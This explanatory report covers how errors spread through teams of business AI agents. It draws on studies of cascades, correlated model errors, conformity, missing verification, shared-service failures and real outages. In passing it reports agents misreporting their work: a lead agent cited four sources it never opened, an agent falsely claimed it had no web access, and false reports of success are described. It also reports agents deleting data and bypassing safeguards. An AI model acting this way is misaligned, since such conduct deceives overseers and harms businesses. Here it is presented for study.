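The full REPA method scores four kinds of error at once (factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance), so it uses matrices instead of single numbers. It handles one-way chains correctly because it adds up a limited set of paths instead of calculating what would happen over endless rounds. If agents work in a loop, it counts each turn as a separate step.

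Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a fully connected group. Their main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They compared the predicted and measured strength of the response using rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted order of the cases is exactly right and 0 means it is no better than chance. REPA averaged 0.84 across the three models. Direct regression, which relates the inserted error to the final answer and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

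The ten settings are seven subjects, such as photosynthesis and blockchain, and three sets of multi-document questions. REPA averaged 0.81 across them, ranging from 0.50 to 0.93. It was much better at ranking the cases than at predicting the size of a change. On HotpotQA its average error was 0.22–0.24, only slightly lower than direct regression's 0.25–0.26. The grader in these tests also received information about the inserted error and was told to ignore it, which may have made the scores more consistent than they should be.

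An error that only one agent received lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2–4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, accuracy fell by 16–27 points. This difference suggests that a company should worry more about a wrong entry in a database that all its agents read than about an error that reaches only one agent. Xie and colleagues measured how far errors spread, rather than their effect on accuracy, and found near-total spread. An error can spread widely with little effect on accuracy because an agent can repeat a false claim that doesn't affect the answer, and other agents may have the correct information from elsewhere.

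REPA can also trace a problem back to the agent that caused it. The agent whose output worsened most isn't always the source, because it may have received bad input. Suppose the billing agent's output worsens by 0.8, but 0.7 of that comes from what the stock agent sent, so the billing agent itself accounts for only 0.1. If the stock agent's output worsened by 0.9 with nothing wrong upstream, the stock agent is the one that needs repair.

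In the recovery experiment, the researchers disabled agents in the six workflows by replacing their instructions, then let each repair method restore the original instructions of at most one agent. Accuracy was 0.32 in the healthy system, 0.17 with the faults and 0.31 after REPA's repair. Restoring the agent REPA chose worked better than restoring a random agent, the last agent or the agent whose output had changed most. In a separate test, REPA located the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for the largest-change method.

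The faults were unusually clear because a disabled agent produced only a placeholder. REPA also had a fault-free run of the same task for comparison, which a company usually lacks when a real order goes wrong. The finding that inherited errors should be subtracted before assigning blame is more likely to apply to business systems than the near-complete recovery is.

In a further test of the method on working systems, REPA selected one agent to receive relevant documents. Compared with providing no documents, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Sending the documents to every agent used far more tokens and was only sometimes more accurate.

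### From false statements to false records

None of these experiments measured how much a cascade harms a business. Their agents answered questions, solved problems and analysed data, and the researchers counted how many agents repeated a claim or how many final answers were wrong. An error that reaches more agents doesn't necessarily do more harm. If all four of the distributor's agents wrongly believe that P-118 comes in a blue box, probably nothing happens, but if only the billing agent has the wrong bank account for a customer, the next refund goes to a stranger.

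An agent may drop a false claim in the next round, which δ measures, but a database keeps a false entry until someone changes it. Even if every agent accepts that order 7731 was for 480 units, the reservation stays at 40.

The false entry can then mislead agents that took no part in the conversation. Suppose the warehouse had 500 free units of P-118. The correct reservation would have left 20, but the wrong one leaves 460. The next morning, the sales agent checks the stock level and sells 300 units to another customer. When the warehouse discovers the mistake and tries to reserve the missing 440 units, only 160 are left. The sales agent decided correctly based on the official record, so a count of agents that had adopted the original error would not include it.

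A database can also create a loop that the message diagram doesn't show. Messages in the distributor's chain may run only from sales towards shipping, but the sales agent reads stock levels that the stock agent has changed. Errors can therefore return to where they started, and ρ(*A*) is no longer zero once the model includes that link. A company using the model would have to include connections through shared records as well as messages.

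Errors can also spread without agents, because business software often contains rules that run automatically when a record changes. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) explains that one user action can set off dozens of rules across several tables, as the output of one rule triggers another. At the distributor, the $800 invoice might update the customer's credit balance, which might release another order that was on hold.

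*World of Workflows* (2026) tested leading models in a copy of the business platform ServiceNow with more than 4,000 rules and 55 active workflows. The models consistently failed to predict the hidden side effects of their actions and broke restrictions without noticing. The paper dates from January, so newer models may do better, but even a perfect model can't predict the effect of a rule it has no way to see.

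Databases can stop errors too. If the billing system rejects any invoice that doesn't match the signed order, it never creates the $800 invoice, however many agents agree on it. For errors that such a rule covers, *c* is effectively 1.

A test has to examine the final records to measure harm. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, such as product returns and insurance claims. Its software compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left, and detects wrong values, duplicates and changes to unrelated records. *OfficePrism* (2026) checks both the agent's report and the database. It calls a false report of success the most dangerous kind of defect, because the user has no reason to check.

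These benchmarks test whether agents complete their tasks, but not how one agent's error spreads to the others. A test of cascades in a business would have to combine the two methods by inserting an error at one agent, letting the others work, and then comparing every database with what it should contain. For order 7731, the shipping record would correctly show 40 cases, but the comparison would reveal 440 units missing from the reservation, $8,800 missing from the invoice, and a second customer whose order the distributor can't fill without sending the first too few units.

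## Why agents accept errors from other agents

When the stock agent received "40" with no unit for order 7731, it could have asked whether the customer wanted cases or units. Agents often skip such checks, for four main reasons. They rely on the work they receive, and they may miss the same things as the agent that made the mistake. In a group, they tend to go along with the majority. Often, nothing compares the finished work with the original request.

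### Reliance on earlier work

The best recent evidence comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a study led by Salesforce. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of business tasks, using agents built on current models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. In one group of tasks, a coordinator resolved customers' tickets using records that other agents held, then updated a customer database. Other tasks involved legal work, a company's accounts and stock software, and contract negotiations.

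The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted each other's claims about what a file or website contained. One lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Another agent claimed to have no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When a false claim like this went unchallenged, the whole team stopped trying.

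Noticing a contradiction didn't always help. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's promise to restock in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing units available, but still gave up on the purchase.

The paper concludes that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable agent, unless the protocol checks for errors. The system may be even less reliable than that, because each extra agent adds its own chance of error. The researchers used software to label most of the runs, so they may have missed cases where an agent did check. They report which failures occur but not how often.

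Agents may accept errors from other agents partly because they treat them as tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other this way, with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they must work as peers. However, another agent's answer is an interpretation, which may be wrong even when it arrives in the same format as a database record.

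Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, makes it possible to estimate what this reliance costs. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the plan, and a critic gave the final answer after seeing both. In one arrangement, GPT-4o was the planner, Claude Sonnet 4 the executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three, the critic. Gemini also answered the same questions alone:

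| Questions | Gemini alone | Gemini as critic, simple handoff | Gemini as critic, structured handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and university exams | 92.4% | 81.4% | 90.9% |
| Formal logic | 84.5% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Programming | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Gemini scored 11 percentage points lower on the exams after reading weaker models' answers in a simple handoff, even though it could see the question and was free to ignore those answers. A structured handoff recovered most of that loss. In programming, the weaker models' answers did not lower Gemini's score, although GPT-4o alone got 31% of those questions wrong.

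Agents can also reject correct work. When Gemini planned and GPT-4o made the final decision, accuracy on programming fell from Gemini's 99.2% to 71.7% with a simple handoff but was 99.2% with a structured one. Better communication alone seems unlikely to explain all the gains from structure. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.6% on programming with structured handoffs, compared with 53.5% for the model by itself, so the format probably changed how the model reasoned as well as what it passed on.

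Barrak's method for assigning blame compares each agent's answer (the planner's, the executor's and the critic's) with the correct one. It records whether an agent "repairs" an earlier error or "harms" an earlier success, and it attributes the failure to the planner if all three answers are wrong. A flawed first plan will therefore look like a strong predictor of failure even if the other agents didn't rely on it, because all three can independently get a hard question wrong. To isolate the effect of reliance, an experimenter would have to give the same executor and critic a good plan and a bad plan for the same question.

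The sender can make matters worse by stating a guess as fact. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted the failures of agent teams on puzzles and found 64 cases in which agents gave incorrect counts without confirming them. The experts who reviewed the runs agreed only modestly about whether an agent had established the facts it needed, so 64 is a rough figure. The billing agent had also received a wrong count stated with confidence when it issued the $800 invoice.

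### Shared blind spots

A second agent's opinion helps only if that agent makes different mistakes from the first. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a set of job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random from the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

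Related models agreed most, but a company can't avoid the problem just by using different suppliers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors. Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the leaderboard's own answers, since two good models that both answer correctly will then both be marked wrong.

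*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap in errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select that model's answer.

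These results weaken the case for making agents reliable by having them vote. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make that case for Lyzr, a company that builds agents. They assume that agents err independently and rarely choose the same wrong answer. If each of five agents is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

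With *p* = 0.05, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.12% for the vote, compared with 5% for a single agent. Now suppose each agent still errs on 5% of tasks, but on 1% of tasks something misleads all five in the same way. The vote is then wrong about 1.1% of the time, roughly nine times the rate the formula gives, and adding more agents can't bring it below 1%. Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors elsewhere in their analysis. Still, a company should measure how often its agents make the same errors on its own tasks before relying on voting. Voting is still useful against random slips, such as a misread digit.

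### Giving way to the majority

In conformity, an agent that would have been right alone changes its answer because of other agents. This differs from a shared blind spot, which would make the agents wrong even if they never interacted.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted psychology experiments in which a person answers a question after hearing a group's answer. Every model tested conformed to some extent, whether or not the majority was right. Models were more likely to conform when they were less certain of their own answer and when the majority's replies sounded more natural. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested conformity on reasoning problems under five patterns of interaction. It examined how conformity varied with the size of the majority and the length of the interaction, and whether it fell when the agent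 was given a more independent persona or asked to reflect on its answer.

Following the majority can be sensible for each agent and still mislead the group. Economists call this an information cascade. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) lists it among five classic failures of collective action. The company has observed four of the five in its own groups of agents.

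Suppose several agents decide in turn whether an order is for 40 units or 480, and both seem equally likely at first. Each sees independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, and announces its conclusion but not its evidence. The correct answer is 480, but the first two agents both see misleading evidence, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and say 40. The third sees evidence for 480, but the two earlier conclusions still leave the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of 40, so it says 40 too. The fourth hears three agents agree, although the third added no support because it would have said 40 whatever it saw. If later agents reason the same way, none of them will correct the error, however many join.

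The third agent could prevent this by reporting what it saw as well as what it concluded. The AI Village agents that searched for a contact list that did not exist had even less evidence, because everything that looked like evidence came from one false claim.

Conformity appears in longer tasks too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, later agents in a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found substantial evidence. These are individual cases, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that open deference is uncommon. Sycophancy and stubborn refusal to revise an answer were among the rarest of the 26 types of failure in its 3,211 failed runs.

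That classification may miss some conformity, because an agent that silently accepts a wrong number doesn't look sycophantic. But the classification is still a good reason not to treat conformity as the main cause of failure. The experiments pressure an agent by showing it a majority view. In the distributor's chain, the stock agent usually hears from only one other agent, so simple reliance on that agent is a more likely explanation.

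### No check against the original request

Even if several agents miss an error, comparing the result with the original request before the work leaves the company can prevent harm. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) found that such checks were often missing or wrong.

The researchers began without a fixed list of failures. Annotators read more than 150 records of runs, each averaging over 15,000 lines, and named the problems they saw. Three of them then labelled the same runs separately. Their agreement was only 0.24 at first, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions over three rounds until it reached 0.88. The resulting list has 14 types of failure in three groups. The shares below come from the first 200 or so runs:

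| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 41.8% | Disobeying the task, disobeying a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation's history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning |
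| Checking the result | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking wrongly |

Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 11.7% of failures, while ignoring what another agent said accounted for only 0.2%. The stock agent accepted the bare "40" without asking for clarification.

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label more runs, and its labels had an agreement score of 0.77 with the experts' labels. The collection grew to more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks.

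The study's failure rates apply only to the setups it tested, though people often quote them as if they described multi-agent systems in general. The rates ranged from 41% for AG2 on maths problems to 86.7% for a system in which a supervisor directed agents for apps such as Gmail and Spotify. The study ran only two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, on the same test, and it used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now very old models. Its list of failures has stayed more relevant than the rates. Changes to ChatDev, including a check against the original objective, improved its success by up to 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes weren't enough, and that better models wouldn't remove every failure in the list because many came from how people had organised the agents.

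Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the same list to 310 attempts to diagnose faults in IT systems. They used newer models, but a single agent carried out each attempt, so the study shows how agents check their own work and not how they check each other's. Wrong checks separated failed attempts from successful ones more clearly than any other problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for the same three models:

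| Model | Wrong checks in failed attempts | Wrong checks in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 50% |

The link between bad checks and failure is partly circular, since an agent that checks its work, declares success and fails has by definition checked wrongly. But Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b also often got the right result despite a bad check, so their success on those attempts is little evidence that they would have caught an error. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring outside evidence, such as an alert that has cleared, before an agent may finish.

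A second model can do some of this checking, but in the Google-led study of scaling agent systems, an orchestrator was much better at catching lost information than wrong numbers. A few lines of code are better than a second model at catching a mistake such as 40 units instead of 480.

### A thousand agents and one proof

Large teams of agents have nevertheless produced work in which a single error would invalidate the result. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents and a researcher wrote in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them.

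One agent led and 999 helped. They received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and an automatic grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared collection.

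This arrangement removes much of the danger in relying on another agent. A helper can use another agent's result without having to trust that agent, because Lean has checked the proof. Even a thousand agents with the same blind spot can't get an invalid proof past Lean, though they may all fail to find a valid one.

Reliable checking wasn't enough by itself. Anthropic's early attempts at the September proof, also meant for Lean, failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving to a platform that kept a shared map of the unproved statements solved the problem. The work also divided naturally into parts, and the second team started with useful results from the first. Zhang, Peng and colleagues call the run a toy experiment, and one success doesn't show how often such a team would succeed.

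No experiment has tested the same large team of agents on the same task with and without a checker. The nearest comparison is a small test of handoffs by Chen and colleagues, in which a code check prevented most broken requirements, mainly by refusing to act. The proof checker Lean also works by refusal, but refusing a business order is more disruptive because it leaves a customer waiting, while a rejected proof only requires another attempt.

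In the Salesforce-led study, agents checked work only where the protocol forced them to, as when an automatic comparison of two outputs returned "FAIL". Reid and colleagues observe that agents do well in software, where programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle most in areas such as law and long-range planning. Barrak's programming questions also had definite answers, but agents still changed some correct answers to wrong ones because no program checked them. A check has to run and be able to stop the work. Easy, reliable checking therefore probably explains much of the difference between the mathematics and the failures above, along with a shared record of progress and a task that divides well.

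### Which business tasks have a cheap check

Some of a company's work resembles a Lean proof in this respect, and some doesn't:

| Task | What a program can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Convert cases to units | Arithmetic, using the case size in the product record | A wrong case size in that record |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Whether the order, delivery record and invoice agree | Goods that nobody should have ordered |
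| Change a computer program | Whether its tests pass | Faults that no test covers |
| Settle a complaint | Whether the refund is within the limit | Whether the customer deserves it |
| Agree a contract | Whether both sides recorded the same terms | Whether the terms are any good |
| Forecast next year's demand | Whether the totals add up | Almost everything important, until the year is over |

Agents negotiating a contract can pass a check and still make mistakes that it doesn't cover. In the Salesforce-led study, 73 of 175 valid agreements had matching terms but missed gains that both sides could have shared. In another scenario, two agents settled a dispute over a service failure for $24,000. They passed all ten checks on the outcome, although the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause.

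Most jobs that cross several departments include some tasks that can be checked automatically and some that can't. A distributor, for example, can automatically check the quantity, price and stock reservation, but not whether a sales agent was right to promise scarce goods to one customer instead of another. An agent team that does well on the first kind of task may still be unreliable on the second, so a company should test the two kinds separately.

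Even the checkable part depends on what the program compares. In the Fermat experiment, the agents had to prove statements that others had set in advance. But an order begins as an email, which an agent has to turn into a statement before any program can check it. If the customer wrote only "40 of the usual", a program can check the arithmetic that follows but can't confirm that the customer meant cases.

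## New dependencies and failures without a faulty agent

The order for 480 units can fail even if the sales agent reads the customer's email correctly and sends the stock agent a complete request. The login service may be down, or two agents with sensible instructions may keep undoing each other's work. Once the distributor's systems are connected, they share more services, and agents react to each other's changes much faster than clerks did.

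### What connected agents share

While the four systems were separate, a fault in the billing program didn't stop the warehouse from picking goods. Once agents connect them, all four agents may rely on the same five services:

| Shared service | If it stops | If it keeps running but goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No agent can interpret a request | An update changes how all four agents read an ambiguous order |
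| Identity service | No agent can get a new token | Agents keep permissions that someone has revoked |
| Data store | No agent can look up the order or product | All four agents read the same outdated case size |
| Message service | Requests wait in a queue or disappear | An agent receives a request late, or twice |
| Cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) | Everything the company runs there may stop | Slow replies lead to timeouts and repeated requests |

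The faults in the last column are usually harder to notice, because the agents carry on working.

Some safeguards increase these dependencies. A token that lasts one minute limits what an agent can do after the company revokes its permission, but the agent needs a new token from the identity service every minute. With an eight-hour token, it could keep working through a one-hour outage of that service.

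Shared services can also be hard to see. The distributor might keep a second supplier's language model in reserve without knowing that both suppliers run their models in the same cloud region. Different models may also make the same mistakes, so a second supplier doesn't guarantee an independent answer.

### Two agents that fail together

In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose the distributor has a main billing agent and a backup, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year.

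Now suppose both agents need the same identity service, which is down 0.5% of the time. Each agent is still unavailable 1% of the time in total, so other faults must stop it for about 0.5025% of the time that the service is up. Both agents are unavailable if the service is down, or if it is up and each has a fault of its own:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.005025

That is about 0.5%, or 44 hours a year, 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. A third billing agent that used the same identity service would hardly help, because all three would still be unavailable whenever the service was down.

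The effect reverses when an order needs two agents, such as sales and stock, to be available at once. At least one is unavailable 1.99% of the time if they fail independently, but about 1.5% of the time if they share the identity service, because some of their downtime overlaps. Sharing a service can therefore make a chain of agents slightly more available, even though it removes most of the benefit of a backup.

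### Loops in which each agent follows its rules

In a feedback loop, an agent's action changes the conditions that it or another agent responds to next. Suppose the distributor's website receives 260 orders an hour and runs on rented servers that can each process 100. One agent saves money by removing a server when less than 70% of capacity is in use. Another keeps the site fast by adding a server when more than 80% is in use.

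| Servers | Capacity in use | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | The cost agent removes a server |
| 3 | 87% | The speed agent adds a server |
| 4 | 65% | The cost agent removes a server |

No number of servers satisfies both agents, so the loop continues until demand changes or someone intervenes. Customers wait longer whenever there are only three servers, but each agent's log contains only correct decisions.

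Delays make the swings larger. If a new server takes ten minutes to start, a speed agent that checks every two minutes could order five servers before the first one is running. The site would then have eight servers with 33% of their capacity in use, and the cost agent would start removing them.

The cost agent could avoid the original loop by calculating the load on the remaining servers before it removes one. Removing one of *n* servers multiplies the load on each of the others by *n*/(*n* − 1). To keep usage below 80%, the cost agent should remove one of four servers only when usage is below 80% × 3/4 = 60%. Alternatively, the distributor could give one agent both goals.

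*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies risks that arise, become much harder to handle or change in kind when AI systems interact. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goals fail to cooperate, from conflict between agents with different goals and from harmful collusion. It also lists factors that make these failures more likely, including network effects and unstable dynamics. The server loop involves unstable dynamics. It exists only when both agents are running, so the distributor wouldn't find it by testing either one alone. The classification is useful for planning tests, but it doesn't show how often these failures happen.

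### Complex interactions and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied failures of this kind, such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and distinguished two features of the systems involved. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't readily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack between steps, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

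Applied to the distributor, the two features give four combinations:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | A clerk retypes each order | A fixed interface copies each order immediately |
| **Complex interactions** | Agents share records, but staff approve the changes once a day | Agents share records and act on them within seconds |

Perrow argued that systems with both features will occasionally have serious accidents even if everyone does their job well. Extra safety devices don't always help, because they add parts that can interact. Such systems are also hard to manage because unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who can use their judgement, while tight coupling calls for central control and a prepared response, and it is hard to have both.

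Other researchers have objected that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, operate complex and tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will occur. For a company, the theory is probably most useful as a guide to design. The distributor may be unable to remove every interaction between its agents, but it can often loosen the coupling, for example by paying refunds once a day instead of immediately. This would make customers wait but give staff time to notice a mistake.

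### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing services, had an outage that lasted more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes it to ordinary automated programs in the company's Northern Virginia region. Language models played no part in the outage.

The outage began in the system that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the latest plan. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, these programs collided:

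1. One Enactor had checked its plan and started to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan at DynamoDB's main address in the region.
4. The second Enactor ran its normal clean-up, which deletes very old plans. One of these was the plan that the first Enactor had just put into use.
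5. The main address now led nowhere. The deletion had also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan, and people had to repair it.

The first Enactor made the same kind of mistake as a sales agent that promises 480 units based on an old stock reading. Every program followed its rules, but the rules failed in a combination nobody had planned for. AWS had three Enactors to make the system more reliable, yet the collision was possible only because there was more than one, which illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices.

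Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers could use DynamoDB again by 2:40. Most of the outage came afterwards, while other systems were recovering.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical machine. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours while DynamoDB was down. When it came back, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines, which cleared the queues. The program had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

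New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. An automatic health check tested some servers before their settings arrived, marked them unhealthy and took them out of service, then put them back when a later test succeeded. The repeated switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered another safeguard, which removed more capacity. Engineers stopped this loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning the safeguard off.

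A company that used AWS for everything could have lost several of the shared services in the earlier table at once. The outage affected the AWS service that issues temporary credentials and programs that process messages from queues. In Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, callers heard busy tones or silence and some staff couldn't sign in. Running systems in a second region didn't protect every customer. For about an hour and a half, customers of the data service Redshift in every region couldn't run queries with one type of login, because Redshift relied on an identity service in Northern Virginia.

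AWS's customer support site had a different problem. It switched to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users. Agents, too, often cope better with a visible failure than with a plausible wrong value.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a health check can remove and to slow incoming work when queues grow. Although the account comes from the company responsible, its explanation of the mechanism is credible because it is detailed and unflattering.

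Language-model agents could make a recovery like this harder. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) considers a proposal to have agents respond to outages first and call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein, an engineer, expects the agents to fix many problems, but warns that in a difficult outage they might make things worse before calling anyone, and that people might then have to work on the outage while the agents keep trying new repairs. This is a prediction, not a recorded case. The AWS engineers did have to turn off automation that was making the outage worse, but it followed fixed rules, so they could work out what it would do next.

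### The US outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week:

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and other online services | A hidden defect, exposed by a combination of ordinary conditions |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network for air traffic control | Incompatible routers, according to its contractor |
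| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking | A software bug in the bank's own systems |
| Reported on 17 November | The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified internal network | A "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance |

Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI had contributed indirectly to the recent outages. He argued that AI is finding flaws in so much software that organisations have to install many fixes quickly and often simultaneously, which strains their systems (Gatz, *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*, 2026). Warner found no sign of an attack but called this assessment preliminary. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), he didn't name the affected systems or establish a common cause in his statement.

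In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Warner's office was more specific, linking the NSA and banking outages to faulty installation of the fixes, or patches. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of the outages. The pressure to install patches is real. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

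This explanation doesn't fit all four outages equally well. JPMorgan's software bug and the NSA's maintenance are both compatible with a botched patch, but neither organisation has published technical details that would confirm it. Gatz notes that customers of several other banks also had trouble, and that nobody has established whether the problems spread from Chase.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the disruption to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handle connections to its email service. Three conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams chat traffic to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically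 redistributed their traffic, which would normally put more load on the remaining servers.

Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that Microsoft's preliminary account traced the defect to a fix the company had installed in July, and that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding at the worst point. But neither account links that fix to a flaw found by AI, and a Microsoft executive denied that AI tools had caused the outage.

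The FAA's network flooded with data during an upgrade from copper wire to fibre. This destabilised 17 of its 22 en route air traffic centres and stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. On 30 November, the contractor L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that moving one circuit to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). L3Harris has asked the manufacturer for a software change. L3Harris's later finding makes a rushed security patch an unlikely explanation for the outage.

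No published evidence shows that any of these outages was a cascade in which agents passed errors to each other. If Warner is right, AI instead contributed to a common cause by exposing many flaws at once, which people in different organisations hurried to fix. The organisations have mostly investigated themselves, and Hanson found no federal account that covered the outages together.

### How often agent cascades have been recorded

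The largest published count of damage by agents comes from Cyera, a company that sells security products for AI agents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Halamish and Tokarev report 344 verified cases relevant to businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, AI systems caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

They started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions among engineers. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. They don't report how often the reviewers overruled the model or what evidence they required to verify a case.

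The totals don't match. Halamish and Tokarev sort the incidents into three categories:

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| Total | 218 |

The 137 cases of damage consist of 65 deletions, 30 disruptions to services or vehicles, 23 hidden errors in data or code, and 19 financial losses. The overall total of 218 matches neither 344 nor 188. The categories may overlap or include some attacks, but the published account doesn't explain the difference.

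Some of the examples are also weak evidence about businesses. One is a user's report that a coding agent deleted much of a Windows drive, and another is about a transfer between a user's own cryptocurrency wallets. Three incidents each involve a bill of exactly $47,000, so some may be retellings of the same event. The summary of the PocketOS incident still describes some data as permanently lost, although the hosting company later recovered the database.

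Halamish and Tokarev haven't published a list of the 188 cases, so readers can't count how many involved several agents or business systems. They describe about twenty examples and identify only one as a multi-agent system. It ran up one of the $47,000 bills in an endless loop, but they don't say whether one agent passed an error to another. Most of the examples involve one agent with too much access or too little supervision.

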